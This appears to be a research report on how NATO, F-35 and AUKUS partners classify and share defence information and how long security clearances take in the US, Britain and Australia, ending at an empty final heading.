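Background information is what participants bring into a programme, and foreground information is what the programme produces. The table shows how NATO's directive divides decisions about what is secret.

| Information | Who classifies it | Who can change the level |
|---|---|---|
| Background | The originator | The originator |
| Foreground | The participants together | The participants together |
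| A compilation from several sources | The sources, by agreement | No separate rule |
| Anything the guide does not cover | The participants' security authorities, after a proposal | The same authorities, by updating the guide |

If Germany brings an existing antenna design to the radar programme, Germany alone sets the design's classification level. Improvements that the three countries' engineers make during the programme count as foreground information, and Germany cannot lower their classification by itself, even if German engineers did most of the work. The participants therefore have a strong reason to record at the start what each of them brought.

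Compilations are harder because facts can become more sensitive in combination. Suppose Germany contributes the radar's operating frequencies and France contributes a list of enemy jammers, both at CONFIDENTIAL. A report that combines them could show which jammers would defeat the radar, so the participants might reasonably want to mark it SECRET. Germany and France have to agree on the level, and the directive's main text has no procedure for settling a disagreement. In practice the more cautious government may have the advantage, since it can withhold its information from the report.

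New discoveries need a faster procedure. If the company responsible for the radar's overall design finds an unexpected weakness, it can recommend a classification to the programme office but cannot make the final decision. Any participant may also propose an interim level where the guide is unclear. The office consults the security authorities and updates the guide if they agree. The directive sets no deadline for this, so engineers may work for some time without knowing how the participants will classify their results.

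### Why other allies cannot simply ask for the file

Germany, France and Spain will mark the radar's test results NATO SECRET, but this does not entitle Poland to see them. A Polish officer with the right clearance and a sound professional reason to see the results would still need the approval of all three countries. The programme office coordinates the request, and the programme's security instruction must set out the full procedure.

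The marking sets the level of protection, but NATO leaves release decisions to the programme's participants, "even for releases to other NATO nations". The 1974 rules let ordinary alliance papers circulate more freely.

The directive does not explain the difference, but it mentions commercial and political sensitivities. The participants have paid for the radar and may hope to sell it to Poland, which could negotiate a better price if it already knew the test results. But the rule can also keep useful information from an ally that may have to fight alongside the participants.

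Release outside the alliance takes more steps. *Security Provision to Be Included in Programme Security Instructions* (2009), a model clause for the six European countries in the Framework Agreement, starts from the usual rule that every participant must consent in writing before jointly owned foreground information goes to an outsider. One participant then acts as sponsor and must have a bilateral security agreement or arrangement with the recipient. The recipient signs a security assurance for that release.

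If the three countries wanted to show Japan their test results, for example, France could sponsor the release under its own agreement with Japan, and Germany and Spain would not need their own agreements for it. This saves a lot of negotiation, but any of the three can still block the release.

### Approving a shared computer system

The radar's engineers will want a common design database, which raises a similar problem of divided authority. They may handle NATO classified information only on accredited (formally approved) systems, even if the system is a single computer with no network connection.

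A national accreditation authority normally approves systems at companies in its own country. If a database has servers in Munich and workstations in Toulouse and Madrid, parts of it fall under three jurisdictions, and every accreditation authority with a legitimate interest in its security must take part in accrediting it. If the companies want to connect their systems to a NATO network, the national and NATO authorities must accredit the connection jointly.

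The authorities work from documents that set out the system's security requirements and tell staff how to operate it safely. The participants have to revise these documents throughout the system's life, from planning to disposal. A weak password policy in Madrid could expose German and French files as well as Spanish ones, so the German and French authorities have a reason to examine the Spanish workstations.

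The industrial directive does not define a legitimate interest or specify what happens if two authorities approve the system and the third refuses. A refusal could presumably keep at least the refusing country's part of the system disconnected. Participants can reduce this risk by involving all the authorities before they buy equipment. The detailed procedures may have changed, because NATO's *Primary Directive on CIS Security*, which covers communication and information systems, replaced most of the previous version in November 2024.

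### What the F-35 partners agreed

Few programmes publish enough to show how these rules work in practice. Eurofighter's *The Programme* names the four partner nations behind the Typhoon fighter (Britain, Germany, Italy and Spain) and the NATO agency that deals with industry on their behalf. The programme's security instructions do not appear to be public, but they affect UK exports. The UK government's *Open general export licence military goods collaborative project Typhoon* allows exporters to ship goods that the instructions classify at NATO CONFIDENTIAL or above only if they have a current written security plan for transporting them.

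The F-35's instruction does not appear to be public either, but one of the programme's agreements is. The US Department of State's *Joint Strike Fighter Program* (2014) contains the memorandum under which the United States, Britain, Australia and the Netherlands agreed to test the aircraft in realistic operating conditions. The memorandum took effect on 17 July 2014 for seven years. It covers only this testing, so the partners' rights in other parts of the programme may differ.

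The F-35 programme office in Washington had three months to draft the security instructions and classification guides, which had to explain how to classify, mark, use, send and protect the project's information. The participants' security authorities had to approve these documents before anyone transferred classified or sensitive unclassified information for the project. For this memorandum, those authorities were the military offices that control special access programmes.

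The instructions also helped the project include Australia, which is not a NATO member. Australia is not a party to the NATO agreements that protect technical information and secret patent applications, so it consented to provisions in the instructions that are at least as strict. A programme can use such provisions to bind a country without waiting for it to join another treaty.

Control over the results was much less equal than in the NATO model. The United States kept the right to release foreground information to third parties, subject to the participants' disclosure laws and policies. Britain, Australia and the Netherlands needed written US consent to do the same, even for information their own staff had produced in the project. In deciding whether to consent, the US government could consider whether it would be willing to release the information to the same recipient itself. All participants,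 including the United States, needed the provider's consent to release background information.

Access was also limited within the project. A participant could request background information that would help with the testing, but the government that held it decided, after consultation, whether the information was necessary or useful. All disclosure, including the test report that the United States would give its partners, had to comply with national disclosure policies, though the participants promised their best efforts to share as much as those policies allowed. If Britain thought that the United States had withheld too much, it could only consult the other participants, because the memorandum ruled out courts, tribunals and any other outside arbiter.

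The American arrangement has some practical advantages. One government can approve a sale or release faster than four, and the United States was paying about 89% of the aircraft's development costs in 2006. But the arrangement leaves partners dependent on American decisions.

### How Washington decides what to share

GAO's *Joint Strike Fighter* (2006), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, describes who made disclosure decisions during the aircraft's development. The US Air Force could approve some disclosures itself. Those beyond its authority went to the National Disclosure Policy Committee, whose members come from the State Department, the Defense Department and other agencies. Separate committees could review stealth and encryption technology.

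The committee could make an exception to US disclosure policy only if the release was consistent with US foreign policy and with US military and security objectives, benefited the United States, and was limited to what its purpose required. The recipient also had to protect the information to the same standard as the United States did. The committee tried to reach consensus within 10 days. If a member objected, up to 20 days of negotiation followed, after which the chairman could decide. A dissatisfied agency could appeal as far as the Secretary of Defense. By January 2006 the committee had granted six exceptions for the F-35.

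The partner governments had no seat on this committee and could not always find out what they were missing. According to Flight International's *Meanwhile, Lockheed Martin and USA face disclosure issue*, a programme official named Schreiber said the partners' aircraft would differ from American ones "in certain areas", but refused to specify the differences because the disclosure policy prevented it.

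### Britain's dispute over its own aircraft

The disagreement became public in March 2006, while the partners were negotiating an agreement on producing and maintaining the aircraft. British and Australian officials told Congress that their countries would not sign without access to the technology they needed to operate and sustain their F-35s (FlightGlobal, *Australia and UK deliver technology transfer ultimatum*). Lord Drayson, the British minister for defence procurement, called this "operational sovereignty". Britain particularly wanted to be able to make urgent upgrades in response to experience in service.

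President George Bush and Prime Minister Tony Blair then said in a joint statement that Britain would be able to operate, upgrade, employ and maintain the aircraft. But officials were still working out the details, FlightGlobal reported. In December the House of Commons Defence Committee, still unconvinced, urged the government not to sign without firm guarantees, and to put most of its effort and funding into an alternative aircraft if it did not get them by the end of the year. Britain had already spent £560 million on the programme by the end of March, according to FlightGlobal.

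When Drayson signed on 12 December 2006, FlightGlobal quoted him as saying that he had received "the necessary assurances". But in late 2009 the United States reopened the question of British access to the aircraft's source code, the human-readable text of its software.

Little about this dispute is public. The partners declined to discuss technology transfer with GAO during the negotiations, and the public statements of 2006 describe what Britain should be able to do with the aircraft rather than which files it could see. Those statements do suggest that a partner has most leverage before it signs. Britain could threaten to leave in 2006, but under the 2014 memorandum its formal remedy was consultation.

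Later evidence shows that paying more did not guarantee better access. During development, each partner's contribution determined its level in the programme, and higher levels brought more access to data and technology. Justin Bronk, an airpower specialist at the Royal United Services Institute, described a different order of access in the International Relations and Defence Committee's *The UK's future relationship with the US* (2025). The table compares his account with the 2006 figures for the countries he mentioned.

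| Country | Share of development costs, 2006 | Partner level, 2006 | Freedom to modify mission software, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 5.0% | I | Greater |
| Italy | 2.5% | II | Less |
| Netherlands | 1.9% | II | Less |
| Australia | 0.3% | III | Greater |
| Norway | 0.3% | III | Less |

Britain and Australia work on their mission data and electronic-warfare files at a shared laboratory in the United States. Italy, the Netherlands and Norway have their own laboratory, but with less access to the software. Australia therefore has more access than two countries that contributed far more to development. Bronk attributed Australia's growing influence in the programme partly to its larger fleet and its importance to the United States in the Indo-Pacific. This is one expert's testimony, and the rules that set these tiers are not public. But if he is right, a partner's access depends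 heavily on its current relationship with Washington, which can change during an aircraft's decades in service.

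## How long does vetting take?

In mid-2026, employees of US contractors waited an average of 197 days for a first Secret clearance and 243 days for a first Top Secret clearance, according to DCSA figures reported by ClearanceJobs, a job site for cleared workers. The median wait in Australia was 70 business days for SECRET and 105 for TOP SECRET. Britain publishes no current figures. A joint programme has to add these waits to the time it needs for assurances, visit requests and release decisions.

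| Clearance | Latest figure | What it counts | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Secret, contractors | 197 days | Average of all first-time cases, from paperwork to decision | 40 days |
| US Top Secret, contractors | 243 days | The same | 75 days |
| Australian Baseline (PROTECTED) | 21 business days | Median, from complete application to decision | 20 business days |
| Australian Negative Vetting 1 (SECRET) | 70 business days | The same | 70 business days |
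| Australian Negative Vetting 2 (TOP SECRET) | 105 business days | The same | 100 business days |
| Australian Positive Vetting (the most sensitive material) | 184 business days | The same | 180 business days |
| British Security Check | Not published | Not applicable | 25 days (2022) |
| British Developed Vetting | Not published | Not applicable | 85% of cases within 95 days (2024) |

The US targets are long-term, government-wide goals from the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) of the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees US vetting reform. The Australian figures come from the country's vetting agency, AGSVA (2026), and cover cases it completed in the 365 days to 26 November.

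### How the counting changes the answer

Australian waits are longer than they look beside the American ones. The 105 business days for Negative Vetting 2 are 21 weeks, or 147 calendar days, and AGSVA starts counting only once the application is complete. Before that, applicants have up to 20 business days to fill in the forms, and AGSVA aims to check them within another 10. A case that used all of that time would take about 27 weeks.

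The Australian figures have also worsened quickly. In the financial year that ended in June 2026, AGSVA took 75 business days for Negative Vetting 2 and 116 for Positive Vetting. In the year to late November, it took 105 and 184. The two periods share about seven months, so the cases it finished after June probably took much longer. One possible reason is that AGSVA was closing its oldest cases, which can raise the median for completed cases for a while even as the queue gets shorter.

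In the United States, the reported time for a Top Secret investigation, which is only one stage of a case, can almost double depending on the method of counting. The Performance Accountability Council has published three figures for January to March 2026. Its *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) gave 57 days for the fastest 90% of cases at the end of the quarter and announced that investigations were the fastest in over a decade. The council's next report gave 90 days for the fastest 90%, apparently over the whole quarter, and 108 days for all cases.

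Congress introduced the "fastest 90%" measure in 2004, and the council switched to counting every case in its report for April to June 2026. In that quarter, Top Secret investigations took an average of 67 days for the fastest 90% and 82 days across all cases. The slowest tenth therefore averaged about 217 days (0.9 × 67 + 0.1 × 217 = 82). Secret investigations averaged 49 days for the fastest 90% and 57 across all cases, so the slowest tenth averaged about 129. People who have lived abroad or have foreign relatives probably make up a large share of the slow cases, and joint programmes are likely to need many such people. The council does not publish separate figures for them.

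The change of method also makes trends hard to read. ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) reported 156 days for contractors' Secret clearances and 227 for Top Secret early in the fiscal year, but these figures covered only the fastest 90% of cases. The later figures of 197 and 243 days therefore do not prove that the process slowed down. Across the government, the fastest 90% of Top Secret cases took 148 days from start to finish in early 2026, down from 220 in summer 2025.

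Even these figures may be too low. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) found that 86% of the timeliness data it sampled were inaccurate or incomplete, and that the times agencies reported for 2020 to 2024 understated the real wait.

### What Britain does not publish

The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* (2023) gives the last detailed British figures. In April 2022, UK Security Vetting finished 7% of Developed Vetting cases within its 95-day target. By November this had risen to 54%, but it was finishing 36% of Security Checks and the lower-level Counter Terrorist Checks within 25 days. Developed Vetting renewals took an average of 255 days.

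The government blamed rising demand, which it linked to a growing job market after the pandemic lockdowns and to events such as the war in Ukraine. In 2023, the vetting service hired more staff and concentrated first on new Developed Vetting cases, according to a minister's parliamentary answer republished on the website Parallel Parliament (2024).

Since then, ministers have described performance only in general terms. In November 2025, an MP asked for average vetting times at each level, and the minister Dan Jarvis replied that the service was meeting its agreed targets but gave no figures (Parallel Parliament, *Vetting*, 2025). He gave much the same answer when asked what share of Developed Vetting cases met the 95-day target (Parallel Parliament, *Government Departments*, 2025).

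The target for Developed Vetting was to complete 85% of cases within 95 days, according to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Developed Vetting (DV) Clearance Applications* (2024). Even if 85% of cases finish on time, a team that needs ten newly vetted people has about a one in five chance (0.85^10) of all ten finishing on time, assuming their cases are independent. For staff in the civil nuclear industry, the regulator makes the final decision and aims to do so within a further 95 days.

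Michelle Scrogham, the MP for Barrow, where Britain builds its nuclear submarines, said in October 2025 that some of her constituents had lost job offers because of delays. In the same exchange, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2025), Jarvis said that the service was processing clearances within the agreed times. Both statements could be true, because the target allows 15% of Developed Vetting cases to take longer than 95 days, and an employer may not wait even that long.

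### Where a case loses time

Vetting has three main stages: the applicant completes the forms, investigators check the applicant's history, and an official decides whether to grant the clearance. US officials call the last stage adjudication. The table shows how long each stage took for contractors' employees, according to ClearanceJobs.

| Stage | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Forms and other preparation | 21 days | 20 days |
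| Investigation | 59 days | 97 days |
| Adjudication | 117 days | 126 days |
| Total | 197 days | 243 days |

Mistakes in submissions add little to the average wait. In April to June 2026, US investigators rejected 2.9% of submissions, for reasons such as missing fingerprints, and each rejection took an average of 12.5 days to resolve. Averaged over all submissions, that is a delay of about a third of a day.

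The investigation takes longer at higher clearance levels because it involves more people. A British Security Check consists of a credit check and searches of criminal and security records, including overseas records where appropriate, according to the Ministry of Defence Police's *UK Security Vetting (UKSV)*. Developed Vetting adds detailed questionnaires and a closer check of the applicant's finances. In Australia, a case can also stall because a referee is slow to complete a report or cannot attend an interview.

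Foreign connections can slow the investigation and the decision, because officials may have to wait for another government's records and then assess any relatives abroad. The United States, Britain and Australia do not appear to publish how much time this adds, so a joint programme has no reliable figure to plan with.

Adjudication accounts for more than half of the wait for US contractors. The figures do not separate the time officials spend on difficult judgements from the time finished investigations spend in a queue. Top Secret files contain more to assess, but the times for Secret and Top Secret are similar, which suggests that queuing explains much of the adjudication time.

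### Why backlogs last

In a steady queue, the number of applications waiting equals the number that arrive each month multiplied by the number of months each one waits. If 1,000 applications arrive every month and each waits four months, 4,000 are waiting at any time.

Australia developed a large backlog of clearance applications after its Department of Defence launched a new vetting system, myClearance, on 28 November 2022. The Australian National Audit Office found that the project had cut its testing short. An internal review had found quality problems in 456 of the old database's 796 columns, and trial data transfers left out open cases, which carried the highest risk. After the launch, some users saw incorrect data or could not log in. The system also sent cases to the security service, ASIO, in a format its computers could not process. Manual workarounds delayed 43,500 applications,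 according to The Canberra Times' *Audit reveals failures with 300m myClearance security system*.

Defence completed more than 75,000 clearances in the new system in 2023–24, or about 6,250 a month. At that rate, 43,500 applications would take about seven months. This estimate is rough because the completion rate comes from the year after the 43,500 figure and combines quick Baseline checks with much longer Positive Vetting cases.

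A backlog takes even longer to clear because new applications keep arriving. Suppose 6,250 arrive each month and the agency wants to cut the wait to three months. That means a queue of no more than 18,750 cases, so the agency must remove 24,750. If it completes 10% more cases than arrive, it removes 625 a month and needs about 40 months; if it completes 20% more, it needs about 20 months.

Defence told the auditors in mid-2024 that it was consistently meeting its timeframes at every level, so it seems to have recovered at about the faster of these rates. But by November 2026 AGSVA was again taking slightly longer than its target times for Baseline, Negative Vetting 2 and Positive Vetting.

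A government can reduce vetting delays for an important programme by moving its applicants to the front of the queue. AGSVA's priority Positive Vetting cases took 84 business days, less than half the overall median for that level. However, prioritising some applicants does not add vetting officers, so others wait longer, and it works only while few cases have priority.

### Do US agencies accept each other's clearances?

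A cleared employee who moves from one US agency to another should not have to repeat the vetting process. The 2018 directive on reciprocity gives the new agency five business days to decide and allows some exceptions. For example, an agency need not accept an investigation that is more than seven years old or that relevant new information has called into question, according to GAO's *Federal Workforce* (2024).

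The most recent transfer time is well within the target. In April to June 2026, DCSA took about two days to approve transfers within the Department of War, as the US government now calls the Defense Department, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). In 2020, transfers into the department took 65 days (The Cipher Brief's *A Background Check Logjam Is a National Security Problem*). The two figures may not cover exactly the same transfers, but the large drop suggests that most of the old delay was administrative.

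There is no reliable figure for the rest of the government. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees clearances, first gave GAO data from 16 agencies for 2019, then found data from 27 more. It did not have a complete list of the agencies that should report. Two of the five agencies that GAO examined, including DCSA, had not reported how often or why they refused to accept a clearance, so the most common reason for refusal is unknown. DCSA said its computer system could not record the number of refusals or the reasons for them.

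Problems with the databases hinder vetting. In GAO's survey of 31 agencies, 28 said the databases sometimes lacked information they needed for a decision. Agencies have to search up to three separate databases, and the intelligence agencies do not plan to use the new system meant to replace two of them. In 2026, GAO's *ODNI Priority Recommendations* still included a recommendation to fix these systems.

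Kweisi Mfume, a Democratic congressman, told a hearing that more than half of the surveyed agencies did not trust other agencies' vetting and felt they had to repeat some of it. An employee's new agency often also decides separately, using different standards, whether the person is suitable for the job, so an employee may be unable to start even when the agency accepts their clearance.

These problems would be harder to solve between governments. US agencies can look up at least some of each other's records, whereas a NATO clearance certificate gives the decision without the findings. The Director of National Intelligence can settle a dispute between two US agencies, but no official can order Britain to accept an Australian clearance. But the improvement at the Department of War suggests that partners could save a lot of time by confirming clearances faster, even if each government kept the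 right to decide.

### Continuous vetting

US officials used to reinvestigate cleared staff at fixed intervals, such as every five years. Under continuous vetting, automated checks search records throughout a person's employment and alert security staff when something relevant appears. Security staff can then learn of an arrest soon after it happens rather than at the next reinvestigation. DCSA stopped offering the old reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions. About 984,000 contractor staff are enrolled in continuous vetting.

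The alerts turn up information that neither the employee nor anyone else had reported, according to the council's supplemental metrics. But officials have to follow them up, which leaves less time for new applications. In April to June 2026, the number of alert cases waiting for investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000. The supplement puts DCSA's total queue at more than 152,000 cases, up from 98,000 in January, and attributes the rise partly to a surge in requests from the military and other agencies. If DCSA kept completing cases at the same rate, a rise of that size would lengthen the average wait by more than half. The council's main report shows a smaller queue of 121,000, perhaps because it leaves out most of the alert cases.

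An unresolved alert can also stop a cleared employee from moving to a new contract. Official waiting times may not include this delay, because the employee already has a clearance. ClearanceJobs reported that industry representatives complained to DCSA that it had no clear deadline for resolving alerts. In a GAO survey described in the National Association of Federal Veterinarians' *Trusted Workforce 2.0 a mixed bag for agencies, contractors so far*, 35% of contractors had trouble getting information about an alert, and 45% said the wider reforms had not changed their ability to manage risk when taking on new staff.

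Australia planned a similar system as part of myClearance. The government approved it in December 2020 but dropped it in November 2023, along with the planned use of artificial intelligence.

### Faster starts and faster checks

Letting people start before their vetting is complete has been the quickest way to get them to work. US agencies can make a preliminary decision from the forms, fingerprints and a few of the most informative checks. In April to June 2026, these decisions took an average of 11 days for posts at the Secret level of risk and 24 days at the Top Secret level. The council estimates that about 80% of workers can start this way, although only about half of the agencies supplied data.

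CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, still had roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance in September 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). Starting early is less useful in a joint programme, because US contractor staff need a final clearance to see NATO secrets.

DCSA cut its backlog of investigations by 56% between January and the end of 2025, to about 117,000 cases, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *FY26 Q1 Personnel Vetting QPR* (2026). Investigations became faster as the backlog shrank. DCSA has since promised faster facility clearances too, with a target of 14 days for most of its checks on companies.

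Thirty-nine of a planned 68 US agencies now use a service that automatically adjudicates less complex cases, which the council credits with getting people to work weeks earlier. DCSA is also using AI to make small decisions within background checks and pass the results to a human. An agency official said this was taking checks from "months to hours" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). The official was probably describing individual steps, since whole cases still took months. Even if AI made the investigation instant, the other stages at their current speed would take an average of 138 days for a contractor's employee seeking a Secret clearance.

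## How much delay have clearance rules caused in joint programmes?

In AUKUS, the submarine and technology partnership of Australia, Britain and the United States, some people have lost jobs and some companies have lost the use of their experts because of clearance rules. The rules do not appear to have delayed the submarines so far. There seems to be no published figure for the total time lost, and the executives, officials and MPs who have given evidence disagree about how serious the problem is.

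Australia, Britain and the United States announced AUKUS in September 2021. Under Pillar 1, Australia will acquire up to eight conventionally armed, nuclear-powered submarines, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Chapter 4*. It will first buy at least three Virginia-class submarines from the United States. Britain and Australia will then each build a new class, SSN-AUKUS, to a common design. Sir Stephen Lovegrove, the British Prime Minister's special representative on AUKUS, told the House of Commons Defence Committee on 19 November 2025 that he expected the first British boat in the late 2030s and the first Australian one in the early 2040s (*Oral evidence*, 2025). Pillar 2 covers other advanced technology, including artificial intelligence, cyber defence and undersea drones.

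Pillar 1 depends on people moving between the countries. The UK Government's *Australia-UK Defence Industry Dialogue* (2026) says that by February 2026 the Royal Navy had trained around 1,000 Australians for the programme, and a growing number of Australian industrial staff were working at the Barrow shipyard in north-west England.

### What the large contractors reported

Three companies do most of Britain's submarine work. BAE Systems builds the boats, Rolls-Royce makes the reactors and Babcock maintains the fleet. Their executives told the House of Commons Defence Committee about their experience of AUKUS at an earlier session, on 21 October 2025 (*Oral evidence*, 2025).

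Steve Carlier of Rolls-Royce, speaking mainly about the freedom to work in another country, did not think the system was "a particular problem" at the present scale, but he expected it to become one as more people moved. Differences in classification did not worry him much. Rolls-Royce and its American partners had worked for many years with two sets of markings and an agreement on which levels matched, and he expected to do the same with Australia.

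Harry Holt of Babcock was more concerned, calling the differences between the three countries' classifications and clearances "probably an irritant" for now, but a growing challenge. Companies may have permission to share a document and still be unsure how to handle it. If an Australian engineer with a Negative Vetting 1 clearance joins a British maintenance team, its manager has to know which British files that clearance corresponds to, and the engineer has to know what the British markings require. This takes little effort for one engineer whom everybody knows, but much more for several hundred people who come and go.

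Calvin Bailey, an MP on the committee, thought the companies were accepting too much. He had worked in an organisation of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the AUKUS countries, Canada and New Zealand, and argued that the three AUKUS countries should handle secrets in the same way and use the same terms. This would save more work later than Carlier's approach, which lets each government keep its own rules, but it is harder to arrange because all three governments would first have to change their national systems.

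Carlier also said that Rolls-Royce had begun its AUKUS work before the public announcement and had already hired the vast majority of the people it needed. The company had run into clearance problems at various stages, he said, and had resolved them with the vetting authorities. His evidence is a good guide to how an established nuclear company handles clearances, but not to what happens to a company that starts recruiting now.

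Michelle Scrogham, the Barrow MP who complained in Parliament that month that constituents had lost jobs because of late clearances, raised the problem with the executives. Steve Timms of BAE Systems replied that vetting had improved a lot as the authorities added capacity, but that demand from other programmes could use up that capacity. Scrogham's constituents were apparently waiting for British vetting for jobs in Britain. If so, the delay came from the national queue, and British recognition of Australian or American clearances would not have helped them.

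### Why small companies find it harder

Trade associations gave a bleaker account on the same day. Andrew Kinniburgh of Make UK Defence, which has about 750 member companies, said its members were finding clearances extremely difficult to get. The Ministry of Defence had stopped companies from sponsoring clearances for other organisations, so a small firm now needed the ministry to sponsor it. He called this "a massive bottleneck", because many conversations about AUKUS are classified.

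The effect could be circular. An uncleared firm with a promising sonar component cannot attend the classified meeting where officials describe the sonar they want. Without that information, it will struggle to show the ministry that it needs a clearance. A large contractor already has cleared staff who can attend, so it hears about the work first.

Lovegrove shared some of this concern. The government requires small companies to have cleared staff and secure communications, and he told the House of Commons Defence Committee that these were difficult to arrange and not always worth the cost. He saw the problem mainly in Britain and to some extent in Australia. He did not want to relax the rules for the most sensitive information, because an enemy that learned a submarine's acoustic signature could find the submarine much more easily.

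However, few AUKUS contracts have been available to small firms, and a firm that waits six months for a clearance loses little if no government offers it work in that time. Matthew Evans of techUK, which represents technology companies, said that Pillar 2 had produced only two innovation challenges. He considered the shortage of opportunities the fundamental problem for companies of every size. Clearances could matter far more once the three governments choose their projects. In November 2025 Lovegrove said that they had narrowed the list to about four proposed areas, but that the United States had not yet agreed to them.

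The complaints have different causes, and only some of them arise from differences between countries.

| Complaint | Who raised it | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Recruits lose jobs while they wait | Michelle Scrogham, MP | The queue for British vetting |
| Small firms cannot get cleared | Make UK Defence | British sponsorship rules |
| Returning experts must apply again | Mott MacDonald, an engineering consultancy | The British clearance ends during work for a partner country |
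| Staff must match three sets of markings and clearances | Babcock | Differences between the three national systems |

Britain could fix the first two by itself, with more vetting officers or a different rule on sponsors. It could probably fix most of the third too.

### Experts who lose their clearance abroad

Mott MacDonald has made the most specific complaint on record about work between the AUKUS countries. The House of Commons Defence Committee's *8th Report*, published on 28 April 2026, quotes the company as saying that experts who support an AUKUS partner can lose their British clearance and have to reapply for it. This costs the company money and prevents the experts from doing useful work in their profession when they return.

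This is probably because a British clearance depends on having a job that requires it. An engineer who spends two years on an Australian contract may have no British post that justifies keeping the clearance. If it lapses, the engineer returns with experience that Barrow needs but has to wait to be vetted again, and officials have to check the two years spent abroad.

The direct loss is probably small across the whole programme. Vice Admiral Sir Chris Gardner, head of the government's Submarine Delivery Agency, told the House of Commons Defence Committee on 2 December that SSN-AUKUS will need 21,000 people in Britain at its peak (*Oral evidence*, 2025). If 1% of them, or 210 people, came back from a partner country each year and each waited 95 days (the British target for most cases) for a new Developed Vetting clearance, they would lose about 55 years of work in total (210 × 95/365). That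 is about 0.26% of the whole workforce's annual work, and the loss would be smaller if they did unclassified work while they waited.

An average like this is a poor guide to the harm one absence can do. If only three people in the country can approve a particular weld on a reactor component, and one of them is waiting for a clearance, a whole team may have to wait. The rule also discourages people from going abroad, an effect that records of vetting times would not capture. An ambitious engineer may turn down a posting to Adelaide if it means months without classified work afterwards.

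Mott MacDonald is one company, and its quoted evidence does not show how many experts it has lost in this way or for how long. But the problem results from the rules, and it will affect more experts as more of them work abroad.

### What the committee asked for, and what followed

The committee concluded that clearances, spouses' employment and tax were making it harder for people to move between the three countries, which would create bottlenecks as the work intensified. It asked the government to set out a plan within six months for "mutual recognition or continuity" of clearances for AUKUS work, and urged ministers to consider an AUKUS visa.

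Mutual recognition would make an Australian clearance count in Britain. Mott MacDonald's experts need continuity, which would keep a British engineer's own clearance valid during a posting to Australia. Britain could probably arrange continuity alone, provided that someone in Australia told the British authorities about any new security concern, but its partners would have to consent to mutual recognition. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, a witness called recognition of clearances and classifications one of the "foundational instruments" of closer industrial cooperation, but said that many of the decisions would ultimately be up to the United States.

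British officials disagreed about the need for an AUKUS visa. In November 2025 Lovegrove said he was "very pro the idea of an AUKUS visa", though he did not know how far work on it had progressed. Two weeks later Luke Pollard, the minister for defence industry, told the House of Commons Defence Committee that the existing immigration system worked for the numbers involved and that he saw no immediate need for a new visa. He promised to keep the matter under review in case a backlog developed.

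Nobody had settled what an AUKUS visa would cover. Holt and Timms supported the idea in general terms, and Bailey suggested looking at the NATO-2 visa, an American visa linked to service with the alliance. The committee's chair pointed out that people on long postings usually want to bring their families. A visa that covered only the worker might therefore change little. No version of the visa would give access to classified information, so an engineer who had one could arrive on time and still have to wait for a clearance.

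Gardner was not worried about clearances either. He said that the three countries recognised each other's equivalents "where it applies" and always applied the highest standard. Applying the highest standard protects secrets well, but it could also mean extra checks for anyone whose own country has a lower one. This may explain why he and Holt saw the same arrangements so differently.

Within three months, on 23 February 2026, Pollard and his Australian counterpart, Pat Conroy, agreed to accelerate work on barriers to defence trade. Their joint statement, published by the UK Government, lists staff mobility, security clearances and cyber security standards among those barriers. The ministers acknowledged that progress would require action by agencies outside their defence ministries. The United States did not take part in the agreement, and the statement sets no deadline.

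An MP later asked what progress the government had made on mutual recognition of clearances. Dan Jarvis answered for the Cabinet Office on 8 June, mentioning no specific step and promising a full response to the committee's report, according to Parallel Parliament. His answer on the visa the same day, in Parallel Parliament's *AUKUS* (2026), was equally non-committal. The government's response appeared on 9 July, eleven days late, as the House of Commons Defence Committee's *1st Special Report* (2026). The committee's six-month deadline for a plan passed in late October. By early December the three governments did not appear to have announced mutual recognition or an AUKUS visa.

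### The exception for nuclear propulsion

The companies that work on submarine reactors complained least, although these reactors are among the most closely guarded technologies in the programme. Britain and the United States have shared nuclear secrets since 1958 under a bilateral mutual defence agreement, separate from NATO's atomic agreement.

Carlier told the House of Commons Defence Committee that the 1958 agreement lets British and American companies exchange information directly, whereas the AUKUS treaty on submarine and nuclear technology covers only exchanges between governments. Rolls-Royce could discuss a reactor component directly with an American company, he said, but would have to go through the two governments to discuss it with an Australian one. He wanted the three countries to extend direct exchange to Australia in time.

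Timms wanted similar agreements for other parts of the submarine. He thought they would be the most effective way to achieve AUKUS's aims.

The 1958 agreement shows that governments can make close industrial cooperation routine even where the secrets are extremely sensitive. But a new agreement would lack some of its advantages. The 1958 agreement covers one field and a few companies, which have had more than six decades to learn each other's procedures. Pillar 2 involves many fields and, if it succeeds, hundreds of firms that have never worked together. Carlier's evidence was also about exchanging information, and does not suggest that the agreement makes vetting faster. Rolls-Royce still had to match British and American classifications.

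### Faster licences, unchanged clearances

The largest reform under AUKUS so far has been to export controls. In August 2024 the three governments announced exemptions that let approved companies, known as the authorised user community, exchange much of their defence technology without individual licences. Nuclear propulsion and some other technologies remain on an American list of exclusions. The exclusion of nuclear propulsion matters little to Rolls-Royce because the company works under the treaties.

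British companies have been slow to join the community. Samira Braund of ADS Group, an aerospace and defence trade association, said the community had about 250 British organisations and about 600 Australian ones in October 2025. Australia could build on an earlier defence trade treaty with the United States. Evans added that many British companies were still wary of anything to do with American arms-export rules after years of finding them difficult.

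Braund also said that some applications for export paperwork had taken four to six months. She thought the wait had fallen to roughly one month after officials cleared a backlog. She gave both figures from memory and offered to check them.

Under the exemptions, a company in the community can receive a controlled drawing without a licence, but if the drawing is classified, the engineer who opens it still needs a clearance at the right level and a need-to-know. Holt said the exemptions were working well for Babcock and had made exchanges a little faster, but he named clearances and classifications as one of the remaining challenges.

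### How much of the delay is due to clearances?

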